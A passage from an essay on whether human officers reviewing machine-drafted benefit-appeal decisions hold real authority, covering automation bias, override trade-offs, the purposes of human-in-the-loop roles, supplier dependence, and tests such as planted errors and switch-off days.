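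Whoever receives the case should probably see the file without the machine's draft. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions where an AI was unsure, 76 of which the AI had got wrong. One form of help from the AI raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, a gain that could be chance. People who saw the AI's answers adopted the incorrect ones more than half the time. A panel that reads the draft first may therefore fall below two-thirds on the drafts where the panel's own view matters most.

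### Overriding, or signing everything

Once the machine is more accurate than anyone in the office, a decider who overrides it makes decisions worse on average, and one who never overrides it appears to be a rubber stamp. Escalating cases to the panel doesn't solve this, because eventually the panel can't improve on the machine either.

Aghion and Tirole partly resolve this difficulty. They distinguish a boss who approves a proposal because she knows nothing about it from one who could overrule it but chooses not to, and saves her interventions for matters important to her. The officer who signs a draft after reading the diary, but would have refused if the diary had recorded daily falls, has exercised judgement. To do that, she must be able to recognise a case that calls for a different answer.

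The expert can also override less often. If she reversed drafts only when nearly certain, she might catch two of the 99.5%-accurate machine's five errors and wrongly reverse one correct draft, raising accuracy to 99.6%. This works only if she knows when she is likely to be right, and Angelova and colleagues' results suggest that most judges do not.

The calculations so far also count every mistake equally. Suppose that the 97% machine refuses 600 appeals, 20 of them wrongly, and that the ordinary reviewer reverses only refusals. She corrects ten wrongful refusals and grants about 17 appeals that should have failed. Overall accuracy falls slightly, but her review is still worthwhile to anyone who thinks that a wrongful refusal is at least twice as bad as a wrongful payment. How much worse it is is a question about ends, which a legislature can settle.

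### What the human is there for

An officer who lowers accuracy may still be doing the job the law gave her. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) complain that lawmakers who require a human in an automated process rarely say what that person is for. They list nine possible purposes, and one person may serve several of them. They do not match the purposes to the two kinds of competence, but for an appeals officer the match would be roughly as follows.

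| Purpose | What the officer does | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Finds wrong, ill-fitting or biased decisions | First-order expertise where no independent check exists; otherwise supervisory competence |
| Resilience | Takes over, or stops the system, when it fails | First-order expertise to take over; an alarm and the power to halt it to stop it |
| Justification | Gives the claimant reasons | Enough fluency to explain the real grounds for the decision |
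| Dignity | Treats the claimant as a person and hears him | Time, and the power to act on what she hears |
| Accountability | Answers for the result | Information, time and power to change it |
| Stand-in | Shows that somebody has done something about automation | Very little |
| Friction | Slows the process down | Time |
| "Warm body" | Keeps a job | Nothing beyond being there |
| Interface | Helps people use the system | Knowledge of the machine and clear speech |

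Correcting a machine takes different kinds of knowledge for different errors. Crootof and colleagues separate plain errors from recommendations that are reasonable in general but wrong for one person. Their example is a system that estimates a treatment's risk assuming the patient can have a blood transfusion, when the patient is a Jehovah's Witness who would refuse one. A hospital receptionist who knew the patient and the assumption could notice the problem, but only a doctor could say how much it changes the risk. Biased results show up only across many cases, so someone has to audit a batch of them.

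As an example of correction, they also cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which used a system called MiDAS to accuse people of fraud and take money from their wages and tax refunds without any human involvement. A later audit found that 93% of the system's accusations were wrong. Of the accusations a human had reviewed, 44% were wrong, which is much better but still dreadful for accusations of fraud.

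Formal authority without real authority harms the decider most when her role is to be accountable. In 2017 the US destroyer John McCain collided with another ship and ten sailors died. Its new navigation system had been unreliable, so the captain chose to run it in manual mode. He did not know that this removed safeguards and let the helmsmen transfer control of the steering without realising it. According to Crootof and colleagues, the Navy charged him with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers over the next decade. The captain presumably knew how to handle a ship but did not understand the machine, so being able to do the work himself would not have been enough to make his authority real.

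Dignity and justification don't depend on the officer being more accurate than the machine. A claimant may want a person to listen to him even if she would decide no better. But listening has little point if she cannot act on what she hears, and if she doesn't understand the grounds for the decision, she can only make up reasons for it afterwards. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) asks for someone with "the authority and competence to change the decision", so an officer who listens politely but cannot reopen the file would not count.

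### Whether anyone can still refuse

The right to reject a machine's work is worth little if rejecting it would leave the work undone. Aghion and Tirole describe a principal who lets an agent act without asking and can stop him later, though stopping him does some harm. She stops him only if that harm is smaller than the loss she would prevent. An agency that lets a machine draft its decisions on appeals is in this position, and as its staff lose the ability to decide appeals themselves, stopping the machine does more harm.

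Suppose an update cuts the machine's accuracy from 97% to 90%, which means 560 more wrong decisions among the agency's 8,000 monthly appeals. If the head of the agency switches the machine off, her eight officers can decide 640 appeals by hand and the other 7,360 people have to wait. Leaving aside the officers' own mistakes, she would switch it off only if she thought one wrong decision was worse than making 13 people wait a month. If she had enough trained staff to decide half the appeals, she would switch it off if she thought one wrong decision was worse than making seven people wait a month. If nobody could decide appeals by hand, all 8,000 people would have to wait, and she couldn't tell them for how long.

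The supplier can make the same calculation, and a supplier that knows its customer cannot manage without it has less reason to fix the update quickly or keep its price down. A contract with another supplier, or a previous version of the machine kept ready to run, would restore some of the agency's bargaining power. Either would let the agency refuse one machine, but it would still depend on machines in general, and it would need people with first-order expertise to tell whether the replacement was better. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) suggests that an organisation with no control over how people use a system may do better to limit its dependence than to refine its internal reviews.

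An officer who rejects the machine's recommendation can also face more blame for mistakes. Alex Albright, an economist, studied bail judges who received an algorithm's recommendation in only some cases. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. She thinks the recommendation reduced the judges' liability for mistakes, since a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice can put part of the blame on the algorithm if that person commits a crime.

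Doctors may face the same pressure. Crootof and colleagues cite a warning by Michael Froomkin, Ian Kerr and Joelle Pineau that once a diagnostic system is good enough, courts may treat following it as the standard of care. A doctor who departed from its advice and harmed a patient would then be liable, while one who followed bad advice might not be. Doctors would defer more and their skills would fade, even though the law still left the decision to them. An agency can reduce this pressure by not penalising officers for reasonable refusals that turn out to be wrong, but it can't do much about the courts.

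### How to tell whether the authority is real

Regulators mostly ask whether an organisation has the right arrangements. In May 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, published a checklist on human intervention in automated decisions. The checklist calls for stronger oversight where the risk to people is higher. According to the law firm DLA Piper, it covers trained users, escalation procedures, logs, performance indicators and operators' authority to override or suspend the system. In a paper published eight months earlier, the EDPS (2025) had warned against assuming that operators have such authority or the means to use it. An agency could satisfy most of the checklist on paper even if its officers never caught an error, so it also needs to test what they do.

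The hidden-error test proposed earlier for certifying supervisors is also the most direct test of real authority, but 20 errors are too few for a precise result. If an officer catches 10 of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 of 100, it is probably between 40% and 60%. Once a panel has checked a sample of her reversals, the agency can calculate whether her review improves the current machine's decisions or would only improve those of a less accurate machine. It should repeat the calculation whenever the machine changes. It must also remove the planted errors before the decisions reach claimants.

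Her reasons for refusing drafts are evidence too. "The assessor saw him at ten in the morning, and the diary puts almost every fall in the evening" applies only to his file and can be checked by a panel, whereas "The weight given to the medical evidence seems low" could apply to any file. The bail study suggests giving particular credit to reasons that rest on facts the machine did not have. Rubber-stamping happens in approvals, so the agency could also pick ten signed drafts at random each month and ask the officer what would have made her refuse them. If she can't answer for any of them, nothing she read could have changed her decision.

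The agency can also switch the machine off for a day. Eight officers working by hand should finish about 32 appeals, which a panel can then mark. Repeating the exercise twice a year would show whether the officers were getting slower or worse. In an agency that relies on supervisors alone, it would show where the appeals go and whether anyone there can decide them. It would also show whether the person with the power to halt the machine is willing to use it. An agency can schedule the exercise for a quiet week, whereas ships' crews find out such things when jamming cuts off their satellite signal.

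Override rates are the easiest figure to collect and the most misleading. In the table above, the ordinary reviewer reverses 44 drafts and the expert only 34. Angelova and colleagues found that the best and worst judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants. The right rate also falls as the machine improves, so a falling rate may mean that officers have stopped paying attention or that they have less to correct. A rate of zero over thousands of drafts from a machine with known errors is a bad sign, but setting a target rate would make things worse. If the agency required its officer to reverse 5% of the 97% machine's drafts, even a perfect officer would have to reverse 20 sound drafts after correcting all 30 errors.

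Aghion and Tirole point out another problem with counting how often bosses overrule their staff. Subordinates don't make proposals they know their boss will reject, so a boss with a great deal of real authority may rarely need to overrule anyone. Officers would likewise rarely need to overrule the machine if the supplier adjusted it to take account of their past refusals. Aghion and Tirole also suggest finding out whose favour people in an organisation seek. If claimants' lawyers begin to write their submissions to suit the drafting machine instead of the officer, they probably believe that the machine makes the decision.
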